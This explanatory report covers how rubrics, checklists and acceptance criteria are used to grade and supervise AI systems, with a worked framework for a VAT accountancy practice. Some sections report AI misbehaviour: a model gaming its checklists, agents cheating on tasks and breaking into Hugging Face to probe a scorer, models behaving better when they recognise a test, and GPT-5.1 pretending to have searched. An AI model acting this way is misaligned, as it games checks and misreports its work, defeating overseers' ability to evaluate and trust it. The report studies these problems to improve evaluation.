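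The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and bug fixes didn't become more common in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to, in which case it lost little by stopping. However, these measures count only problems that somebody noticed quickly, so they would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to change next year.

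The result may also be too optimistic for other professions. Software companies can usually run automated tests on a change before it takes effect, and can often reverse a bad one within minutes. A law firm has no such test for a letter of advice and can't undo the letter once the client has read it. If the firm's output doubled and its partners began approving letters without comment, complaints might not rise for years.

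He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output. They also suggest deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. A law firm could do the same by listing the kinds of letter that may go out unread and checking a sample of them every month. Otherwise its busiest supervisors will decide letter by letter what to leave unread, without telling anyone.

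## How are checklists and success criteria used to instruct and grade AI systems?

Like the two partners who disagreed about a letter, AI developers need a shared standard for judging work, but they have far more work to judge. Good advice can take many forms, so an answer key doesn't work for most professional tasks. Developers instead pay professionals to write rubrics, which are success criteria with points attached, and often have another AI system apply them. Developers use the scores to compare systems, decide whether one is ready for customers, and train the next one.

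### From a rubric to a score

An expert writes a task and a list of criteria for what a good response should contain and what it must avoid, with points for each criterion. The AI system attempts the task without seeing the list. A person or another AI system then decides whether the response meets each criterion, one at a time. Finally, a program adds up the points and divides the total by the most a response could earn.

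Suppose a client has lost her case, and a firm asks an AI system to draft a letter about whether she should appeal. The last day to appeal is 14 May. Here is how two drafts might score:

| Criterion | Points | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains accurately why the client lost | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives a realistic view of her chances on appeal | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates what an appeal would cost | 7 | 7 | 0 |
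| Lists the documents she needs to send | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the correct deadline | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Gives a deadline later than 14 May | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total out of 40** | | **24 (60%)** | **20 (50%)** |

Letter A gives the wrong deadline, 21 May, so the client could lose her right to appeal. Letter B leaves out details, but she can phone the firm and ask about them. Adding up the points still puts letter A ahead, despite a penalty for the wrong date. The firm could raise the penalty to 20 points, which would cut letter A to 30%, but on a longer rubric the other items could outweigh the penalty again. It would be safer to fail any letter with a wrong deadline, whatever else it contains, and use the points only to rank the rest.

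Some tests fail a response that misses even one criterion. GDP.pdf, a test by the company Surge AI, consists of questions about long professional documents and has 1,275 criteria written by experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of tasks. A system can score this low and still meet most criteria. If it met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time and its failures were unrelated, it would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. All-or-nothing scoring suits work where every item is essential, but it would penalize a clumsy sentence in the appeal letter as heavily as a wrong deadline.

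### Grading medical advice

OpenAI released the best-known set of professional rubrics, HealthBench, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for telling a patient who missed a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to take a double dose.

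HealthBench adds up points across criteria, so a dangerous answer can still earn many of the points for other criteria. Averaging across questions also hides failures. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that systems doubled their average scores within a year, but that performance was about a third lower in the worst case. It describes their handling of emergencies as unreliable.

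Researchers outside OpenAI can use the same rubrics. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, entered 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and graded the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), perhaps partly because they averaged only 283 words. Some rubrics named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained that claim, a rate that can't be inferred from the average score.

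Agnoli's team also checked whether the pages each overview cited supported its claims. Better-supported overviews were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria. Like the partner who signed off the limitation note, a supervisor who checked only the citations could therefore miss bad advice.

### Doctors against ChatGPT

In April 2026, OpenAI published *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), a harder test based on work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians wrote and settled the rubric for each example over three phases. In about a third of the examples, a physician was trying to make the system fail. The researchers also asked physicians in the relevant specialty to answer every task themselves, with web access and no time limit.

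OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, gives the results by type of work. ChatGPT for Clinicians is a version of ChatGPT for medical staff that runs on GPT-5.4.

| Type of work | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 alone | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on a patient's care | 51.0 | About 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |
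| All tasks | 59.0 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

A rubric also gives points for things a busy doctor might sensibly leave out, so the physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that they got most cases wrong. Format seems to affect the writing scores a lot, because GPT-5.4 nearly doubled its writing score when it ran inside the clinicians' product, while its score for advice on care hardly moved. Perhaps the product's instructions match the note format the rubric writers expected.

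The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also graded the answers. However, OpenAI made difficult examples about 3.5 times as common as in the original pool, and chose them because its recent models had struggled with them, which should have lowered those models' scores compared with their rivals'. The data are public, so another group could regrade the answers with a different model.

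OpenAI also changed the scoring because long answers tend to meet more criteria simply by mentioning more things. An answer now loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. When GPT-5.4 wrote answers that were about 1,300 characters longer, it gained 3.9 points before the penalty. If the penalty applied to all of those characters, it would remove 3.8 points, almost the entire gain. A firm that grades letters with a rubric could add a similar penalty, since its drafts will probably get longer without one.

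### Comparing whole pieces of work

OpenAI's other large test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers work such as legal memos, spreadsheets and slide decks. Professionals with 14 years' experience on average wrote its 1,320 tasks, which span 44 occupations. Most of the published results come from 220 of these tasks. For each one, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison often took over an hour.

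This method needs no rubric, since graders only say which piece is better, and they can consider qualities that nobody thought to list. However, a draft can beat a poor human effort and still be unfit to send. The blinding was also imperfect, because graders could sometimes recognise a system by its style.

The best system in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of tasks. Other experts reviewed the tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse than the human expert and classed about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If GPT-5 did worse on about six tasks in ten, it failed catastrophically on nearly 2% of all tasks. A manager might accept a junior whose memos were weaker than a colleague's more than half the time, but probably not one who made such a serious mistake once in every 50 or 60 tasks.

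Patwardhan and her colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the AI system first and doing the task herself if the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the time the system takes, *R* is the time she needs to review its work, *w* is the chance the work is good enough, and *H* is the time she would take to do it herself. *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 would therefore save her only about 11% of her time, even though it works 90 times as fast as she does. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, she would lose time.

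Review takes up much of the saving. The formula makes this way of working look better than it is by assuming that she always recognises bad work when she reviews it, and worse by assuming that she starts again after every bad draft, when she could often repair it. Newer systems have a higher *w*, but unless *R* also falls, this way of working can't take much less than two hours per task.

The company Artificial Analysis runs an updated version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares the work of two AI systems. Gemini 3 Pro was the judge in an earlier version, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The wins and losses are converted into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857)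 and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). Each rating is uncertain by about 25 points either way, and a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the three are effectively tied. The ratings also don't measure whether any system's work is good enough for a client.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that scores like these should track real usefulness, but that the tasks are too well defined for a high score to mean a system could do the whole job. GDPval's results support this. When its researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Junior staff also get short instructions, but they can ask a colleague what the partner usually wants.

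### Can an AI system grade like an expert?

Having physicians grade every answer against 48,562 criteria would be too expensive, so developers rely on AI graders. They check the AI graders by having experts grade a sample of the same responses, then comparing the two sets of grades.

On HealthBench, the AI grader did slightly better than the physicians at matching a physician's decision. When Agnoli's team repeated this check on 3,000 examples, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 for agreement with physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 with one another. The measure has a maximum of 1 and gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed. On GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and a specially trained AI grader agreed with them 66% of the time. Neither figure is very impressive, because choosing at random between two documents would match an expert's choice about half the time.

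The experts disagree so often that an AI grader could match them as well as they match each other and still be a poor judge of quality. The comparison also gives little information about which mistakes the grader makes. Random errors mostly cancel out over 5,000 conversations, but a consistent preference for confident or long answers still skews the overall results. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models tend to favour their own writing when judging, which is a reason not to let a system grade models from its own family.

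Some developers use disagreements between graders to improve the rubric, as supervisors can with disputed files. For *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that talk to patients, clinicians practised on sample conversations for three rounds and then graded 75 others. Where the clinicians' grades consistently differed from those of a panel of AI judges, the researchers looked for ambiguous wording in the rubric and rewrote it. They counted two grades as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale. This is lenient, because two people grading at random would agree about half the time.

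AI systems can also help write the criteria. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a model drafts weighted criteria for each case, and physicians send back corrections until they have none left. This is faster than writing the criteria from scratch, but a tired physician may approve a plausible draft without noticing what it omits. Comparing a few of these rubrics with ones that physicians wrote without a draft would show how often this happens.

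### Training on checklists

Developers also use criteria to change how a system behaves. Many train a system with a reward model, a second model that has learned from people's preferences to give each answer a single score. Nobody can easily tell which qualities raise that score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a project with researchers at Apple, replaced the reward model with a separate checklist for each of 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots.

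The researchers first had small models write good and bad answers to each request. A larger model then wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail and weighted each item from 0 to 100. The small model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The larger model scored both on every item, and a program checked items such as "contains the word 'dense'". The researchers took a weighted average of the scores, kept the pairs of answers that differed most on some item, and trained the small model to prefer the better answer in each pair.

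Training with checklists was the only method tested that improved the model on all five tests. On one that counts how often an answer satisfies every constraint in a request, it raised the score from 71.4% to 75.3%, while training with Skywork, a leading reward model, lowered it to 69.5%. But on a test of general helpfulness, Skywork raised the model's win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, and checklists raised it only to 36.2%. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Checklists were better at teaching a small model to follow detailed instructions, and much larger models might respond differently.

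Checklists based on actual failed answers also generally produced a better model than checklists drawn straight from the request. This fits the advice that a surgeon's checklist should contain the steps people really miss.

The model also learned to game its checklists. In early experiments, it sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of an answer, presumably because an overview can touch on every item. The researchers added an item to every checklist for whether the response addressed the request directly, avoided padding, and suited the context. They don't report how much this reduced the problem.

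Their scoring also has the weakness seen with the appeal letter. They define an acceptable answer as one that meets every item, but train on the average score across items, so the model can learn to prefer an answer that fails on something essential. Safety is a particular concern because, in the researchers' tests, the checklists picked the safer of two answers 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. The researchers say their method isn't a substitute for safety training.

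OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics. Used this way, a rubric resembles a supervisor's corrections more than an exam. Once developers have trained a system on a set of criteria, they need new criteria to test it, just as a supervisor can't test juniors on a case they have already discussed.

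### Telling an agent when it has finished

A supervisor who gives an AI agent a task can also state the conditions the result must meet, which software teams call acceptance criteria. A programmer might tell an agent to fix a fault and keep working until automated tests pass. A law firm might tell one that a document index is complete when every document in the folder appears once, in date order, with a working link. The agent can check those conditions itself, but it can't check as reliably whether a document is missing from the folder.

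GDPval tested such instructions on GPT-5, which often produced files with obvious faults, including black squares in over half of its PDFs. The researchers gave it a list of compulsory checks. Before submitting anything, it had to turn each page into an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, compare the files with the request, and start again if it found a fault.

The agent inspected its work this way in 97% of tasks, up from 15%, and the black squares disappeared. Experts preferred its work to the human's about 5 percentage points more often. The researchers also had it make four attempts and pick the best, so the checks may not explain the whole gain.

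But serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell only from 86% to 64%. The agent did the check almost every time and still submitted faulty slides most of the time. A supervisor who saw only the log would see nearly perfect compliance, much like in the Copenhagen surgical records, although here the agent had actually done the check.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Software should be the easiest work to grade, because programs can test other programs. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding ability, contains 500 faults from real software projects. An AI system reads a description of each fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each problem before including it.

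OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests for 35.5% required details that didn't matter, and those for 18.8% checked for features that the description never mentioned. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a programmer who fixed the fault without using that name would fail. In another, the tests covered three faults, only one of which was in the description.

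The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. That is still enough to make small differences between the best systems meaningless. Because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, it was also unlikely to find tests that were too easy. Similarly, a firm that reviews a rubric by reading only the rejected letters is unlikely to notice if the rubric lets bad letters pass.

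Some systems had also been trained on the answers. The faults and their fixes were public, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. A higher score could therefore come from better programming or from having memorized more of the answers.

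OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. This audit did look for tests weak enough to let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

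The best systems passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or remembered answers may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some systems copied solutions from the projects' records.

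OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, but it also published evidence against its own models' scores. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable. The lower figure may partly reflect a narrower definition, since "unsolvable" excludes tasks that are broken because their weak tests are easy to pass.

OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately, as in GDPval. This should reduce the problem of leaked answers, though it costs far more and the criteria can still be wrong. A cheaper safeguard is to test a rubric before adopting it. A firm can grade several pieces of work that its partners already consider good, including some that solve the problem in an unusual way, and a few that look good but contain a serious mistake. If the good work fails or the flawed work passes, the firm should change the rubric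 before blaming anybody's work.

### How should a grader count cheating?

A system can also pass a sound-looking test without doing the intended work. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. METR didn't consider either number robust.

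The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because of a single scoring rule. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to know how much useful work the system would do. But some of the attempts that involved cheating might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible, so 11.3 hours may understate what the system can do. For a supervisor, the frequency of cheating matters at least as much as either estimate, and she would need the developer to publish it separately.

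METR also found that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

Rewarding people for their score on a measure distorts their behaviour too, but a supervisor can usually rely on a junior to know that hacking the exam board is cheating. With an agent, she should state which methods are off limits and block them where she can. It would also help to keep the scoring code and answers out of the agent's reach, and to have a person read some of the successful attempts.

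### When a system recognises the test

Developers use scenarios to find out how a system behaves when it has a chance to do something wrong, such as hiding a mistake from its user. The result is hard to interpret if the system can tell that the scenario is a test, because it may behave better than it would in real use.

AI systems can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

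Suppose a system misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer would think the problem had almost halved, but the rate customers see would still be 10%.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to consider written rules against deception before acting. In their scenarios, the rate at which it secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers edited that reasoning, the models misbehaved less if they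 thought they were in a test and more if they did not. The training may well have worked, but some of the improvement, though nobody knows how much, probably came from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal verdict on the model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Apollo thought it would learn little about the model's real tendencies without much more work. Counting these remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a system recognises a test, since it may do so without writing that it has.

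Anthropic tried another approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Its researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and suppressed them. The model then behaved somewhat worse in some scenarios, which suggests that recognizing tests had been improving its results. This check is useful, but customers can't run it because they lack access to the model's internals, and the researchers can't be sure that they suppressed the right patterns and nothing else.

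Developers can also make the tests more like real work. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described taking past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a newer model write a new reply. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, which nobody had written a scenario to test. The method is harder to apply to agents, because someone has to simulate every email, database and payment system the agent would use.

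A firm that uses an AI system has the advantage of real work to check. It can plant test files that look exactly like ordinary ones and compare the system's error rate on them with its error rate on a random sample of live files. If the system does much better on the planted files, the firm should trust the rate from the live sample and find out what revealed that the planted files were tests.

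## How could a professional body build and test a framework for both?

A professional body could start by studying how people do the work and listing the ways it goes wrong. It could then sort tasks by the harm an error would cause, and assign each failure to a checklist item, a scenario or a success criterion. Next it would try the framework in a few firms, measure which errors people catch with it, and revise it, removing any item that doesn't help them catch errors.

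HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, already does some of this. Its *Tax agent toolkits* (2014) describes checklists of common errors in tax returns, which HMRC writes with help from accountants and updates every year. CIPP's *Toolkits to help reduce errors* (2014) reports that two-thirds of respondents to a survey in late 2013 said the toolkits reassured them and helped them spot possible errors. A common complaint was that the toolkits took too long. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the toolkits prevented errors.

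A fictional accountancy practice, with invented figures, illustrates the rest of the procedure. Six juniors together prepare 100 VAT returns a month, an AI agent prepares another 100, and one qualified accountant supervises them all. Value added tax (VAT) is a tax that businesses add to their prices. Each business subtracts the VAT it paid on purchases from the VAT it charged and reports the difference to HMRC on a return.

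### Finding out how the work is done

Task analysis means breaking a job into steps and recording what a person needs to know, decide and do at each one. An analyst could sit beside a junior as she prepares a VAT return, ask her to think aloud, and draw the steps as a diagram. The junior collects the client's records, gives each sale and purchase a VAT code, compares the totals with the accounts, gets the client's approval and submits the return.

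The analyst can see these steps, but often not the judgement behind them. Experts find their judgement hard to describe in general terms, so interviewers ask about a specific difficult case. The expert tells the story once, then goes through it again while the interviewer asks what she noticed at each decision, what else she considered, and what a beginner would have missed. The supervisor might recall a café whose return looked normal until she saw that it had paid too much in card fees for the sales it reported. The interview may be the only way to find that check if nobody has written it down.

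Irons, Cooper and colleagues interviewed 24 specialists to study scientific tasks such as identifying genes (*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, 2024). They point out that their interview method focuses on difficult decisions and can miss simpler tasks. A framework based only on interviews might therefore leave out the dull steps that experienced people forget, which are the best candidates for a checklist.

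An analyst can't rely on an AI agent's account of its own reasoning, but she can read the log of its actions, run the agent on old returns, and change one fact at a time to see whether the result changes as it should.

The juniors need to take part because they know which shortcuts people take, and they should be able to describe those shortcuts without their supervisor in the room. The body should also include the people who maintain the agent, and clients, who know which records never reach the accountant. HMRC commissioned similar research to find the points in the year when errors arise, using in-depth interviews about how businesses and their accountants work together.

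In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) show one way to decide how many people to study. They watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents. After eight sessions they drafted a framework, then checked it against each of the other 11, dropping one stage and adding a link between others. They stopped when nothing new came up.

Participants will disagree about how to classify some tasks. In the study by Irons and colleagues, two researchers scored each task separately. About 20% of their scores were opposites, such as yes and no, and they settled these by discussing their reasons. Another 15% were one step apart, which they averaged. Averaging is risky when rating how much harm an error could do, because "medium" and "high" may call for different checks. The body could use the stricter rating during the pilot, record the other, and reconsider both once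 it has data. If people disagree about what happens in practice, someone should observe the work.

### Matching failures to tools

HMRC's *Exploring views of business reporting errors to support MTD upstream compliance* describes three kinds of tax error: poor record keeping, not knowing a rule, and misapplying a rule. A checklist suits many record-keeping errors, a worked example can teach a rule, and scenarios give practice in applying it.

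The practice's list might begin like this:

| What goes wrong | Harm | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| The return leaves out sales from the client's website | Medium | Checklist |
| A new supplier's invoices have the wrong VAT code | Medium | Checklist |
| Somebody changes a figure after the client approves it | Medium | Checklist |
| The client claims VAT on a car that staff use privately | High | Scenario |
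| An error turns up in a return the practice has already submitted | High | Scenario |
| Nobody can tell where a figure came from | Medium | Success criterion |
| The agent miscodes every invoice of one kind | High | Success criterion for the agent as a whole |

The list should include mistakes that nobody has made yet. *HMRC Toolkits*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS), criticises HMRC's checklists for focusing on past errors when the law keeps changing. The practice could add likely failures whenever a tax rule or the agent's software is about to change.

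### The checklist, scenarios and success criteria

The practice uses its checklist just before it submits a return. A junior who didn't prepare the return asks for each answer and writes it down:

1. How many sources of sales does the client have, and how many are in the return?
2. What is the difference between the return's totals and the accounts?
3. How many suppliers, customers or products are new, and how many of their VAT codes match the invoices?
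4. How does the VAT due compare with the same quarter last year, and what explains any large change?
5. What figure did the client approve, and what figure is on the submission screen?

HMRC's *VAT reporting (part 7)* includes most of these checks among its controls. Software could run the second and fifth checks, and the junior would then look only at returns where the figures differ.

The first scenario is about a rule that people misapply.

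*A builder's return claims back £9,000 of VAT on a new van. He has never made such a large claim, but the invoice is in the folder and names his company. What should the preparer do?*

The preparer can include the claim and record the reason for it. *Now suppose the invoice is for a car that the builder also drives at weekends.* A business can't normally reclaim the VAT on a car that people can use privately, so the preparer should leave out the claim and ask the supervisor.

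The second scenario is about a mistake in the records.

*A café's sales figures leave out one Saturday. The preparer finds the missing till report in an email, three days before the return is due.*

The preparer can add the sales and note the correction. If the missing Saturday was instead in the previous quarter, and the practice has already submitted that return, the preparer should escalate, because somebody has to tell the client and decide how to correct the return.

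To succeed, a return must have no serious error, which the practice defines as one that changes the VAT due by more than £100 in either direction. Overstatements count because an agent that always overstated the tax would satisfy HMRC but make the client pay too much. Someone who didn't prepare the return must also be able to trace any figure to its source within five minutes, and the practice must submit the return on time with the client's approval.

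The supervision has its own criteria. The practice should catch at least 80% of seeded serious errors before submission, and the supervisor should send back no more than 5% of the sound returns she reads and answer every escalation within a working day. The first criterion tests the checklist and the supervisor together, so the practice should record who caught each error.

Both halves of the work can share most of this:

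| Part | Shared | Juniors | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | The same five items | The preparer answers | The log and client records supply the answers |
| Scenarios | The same limits on what to decide alone | Discuss the cases, then face new ones | Repeat altered versions after every update |
| Success criteria | The same standard for a return | Progress over time | No repeated error across returns |
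| Random sample | 18 returns from each half | Three from each junior | Six more to cover each kind of transaction |
| Stop rule | The same definition of a serious error | Closer checks on one person | A halt to all similar returns |

An AI agent needs repeated tests because it may respond differently to the same request. An agent that handles a scenario correctly 20 times out of 20 could still have an error rate of up to about 14% on that scenario. A junior who gives the right reasons once provides better evidence that she has understood.

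### Sampling and stopping

Before submission, the supervisor reads the 20 riskiest returns in full, ten from each half of the work, and a random 18 of the other 90 in each half. The riskiest returns include those with property sales or unusually large refunds.

Suppose five of the agent's 90 ordinary returns contain a serious error. The sampling formula, adjusted for a small pool, gives her about a 68% chance of picking at least one faulty return in a month, and 97% over three months. If she overlooks 30% of the errors in the returns she checks, her chance of finding one in a month falls to just over half. The six extra returns help her find errors that affect only one kind of transaction. HMRC similarly warns against relying on a "top 10" check, and recommends looking at one transaction from each of many suppliers or customers.

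The practice also agrees in advance when the agent must stop. If anyone finds a serious error that the agent could repeat, the agent may not submit returns with that kind of transaction until somebody has fixed the cause and checked its earlier returns for the same error. If two of the 18 random returns contain serious errors, the agent stops altogether until it passes a test on 50 old returns. It also stops if the supervisor doesn't have time to finish her sample. If a junior makes two serious errors in a quarter's sample, the supervisor finds out why and reads all of that junior's returns for a month.

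If 1% of the agent's ordinary returns have serious errors, the two-error rule will stop it about one month in 70. If 10% do, the rule will stop it in a given month about 55% of the time, and within three months about 91% of the time. That assumes the supervisor spots every error in the returns she reads, so the rule will take longer than these figures suggest. The practice could stop the agent after a single error instead, but it would then stop even an agent with a 1% error rate about twice a year.

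### How long does the supervisor need?

Here is a rough estimate of her hours each month:

| Task | Juniors' returns | Agent's returns |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk returns (ten in each half, 30 minutes each) | 5 | 5 |
| Random sample (18 in each half, 20 minutes each) | 6 | 6 |
| Extra returns to cover each kind of transaction (six, 20 minutes each) | 0 | 2 |
| Escalations (10 minutes each) | 2 | 3 |
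| Coaching six juniors | 3 | 0 |
| Testing the agent and updating its instructions | 0 | 2 |
| Seeded errors and records | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **17** | **19** |

The total is 36 hours, or about a quarter of a full-time month. At six minutes per return, the checklist takes another 20 hours of the juniors' time. The agent saves time on preparing returns, but on these figures it needs slightly more supervision than the juniors do.

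If the agent prepared twice as many returns, the supervisor's time on it would rise from 19 hours to 27. High-risk returns and escalations would double, but the random sample could stay almost the same size. Most UK VAT returns for periods that end together are due on the same day, so unless the practice finishes some early, much of her month's checking will fall in the last week, when she is most likely to rush.

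The 20 minutes per return is a guess. As with fan-out, the practice should replace it with the time she needs to catch most seeded errors.

### Piloting and pruning

The body could try the first version for three months in three practices, including a small one. That would be long enough to find confusing questions and unrealistic time limits, but not to show that the framework prevents errors.

After six months, the practice in the example will have used each checklist item 1,200 times. If an item has never caught an error, either the error is rare or people are ticking the item without doing the check. The practice can find out which by planting the error a few times. If people catch it, the error is probably rare, and the practice can remove the item unless a single miss would be disastrous. If they miss it, the practice should fix or replace the check.

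Park and colleagues found that developers also turn repeated guidance into reusable instructions for their agents. The practice could write such an instruction when the supervisor corrects the same mistake twice, then see whether it makes a checklist item unnecessary.

### What others have proposed

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out one of the most detailed published procedures, the Human–AI Integration Framework. A team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how much harm an error would do, and how well the AI system has done that task before. The team then uses a table to convert these ratings into one of four levels of autonomy or to rule out AI. At the second level, a person reviews everything the system produces. At the third, a person reviews a sample, starting at 20%. Every output has a named human owner, and any team member can lower the level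 immediately.

The choice of harm level would make a large difference to the VAT practice. If its agent has a long record of good work and an error would do "medium" harm, the framework allows sampling. If an error would do "high" harm, which includes legal and financial consequences, a person must review every return. Bara suggests allowing 30–60% of the time a person would take to do the work for this review. For 100 returns that would each take a junior two hours, that is 60 to 120 hours a month. Two partners who disagreed about whether the harm was "medium" or "high" could therefore disagree about whether the agent was worth using.

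The framework also bases promotion partly on time instead of the amount of work. An agent can move to the highest level after eight cycles, typically of two weeks each, if its error rate is low enough. If the team checked three pieces of work in each cycle and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%. Requiring a minimum number of checked pieces would be safer.

Bara demonstrates the framework on an invented software team and acknowledges that it has had no full empirical evaluation. He describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates, so a professional body could use them as starting points for a pilot but shouldn't yet write them into a standard.

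Irons and colleagues came closer to a test by trying 18 criteria on nine real scientific tasks. They used the criteria to decide whether an AI system should do a task alone, advise a person, or work through it with them. The results looked sensible, with routine tasks scoring low and complex, uncertain ones scoring high. But the researchers didn't measure whether people did the tasks better after following the recommendations. They also added up points across the criteria, so a task they had rated high-stakes, photographing biological specimens, came out as the best candidate for automation because it was simple in other ways. The researchers recognise that some factors may need to override the total.

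Park and colleagues based their framework on observation and then used it to analyse discussions on Reddit. This is good evidence that the framework describes what experienced developers do, but those developers may still miss errors.

Other proposals are more conceptual. *SCAN* (Tsim and Gutoreva, 2026) sorts tasks by what the worker already knows, which suggests that juniors at the practice shouldn't check a kind of return they couldn't prepare themselves. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent gains authority one skill at a time, after it has shown competence and a person has approved the change. The practice could then check its agent's work for ordinary shops more lightly while still reviewing imports in full. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for clear responsibility, monitoring and results that others can verify.

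*Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) suggests that a system needs more than 95% accuracy to work without human involvement. At 95%, the VAT agent would get five returns wrong every month. That might be fine if each error cost £10, but not if one involved the builder's car.

### A fair test

The body could recruit 24 practices and divide them at random into four groups. All would collect data for three months before the first group started using the framework, and another group would start every three months after that. As in the Norwegian surgical trial, the practices still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

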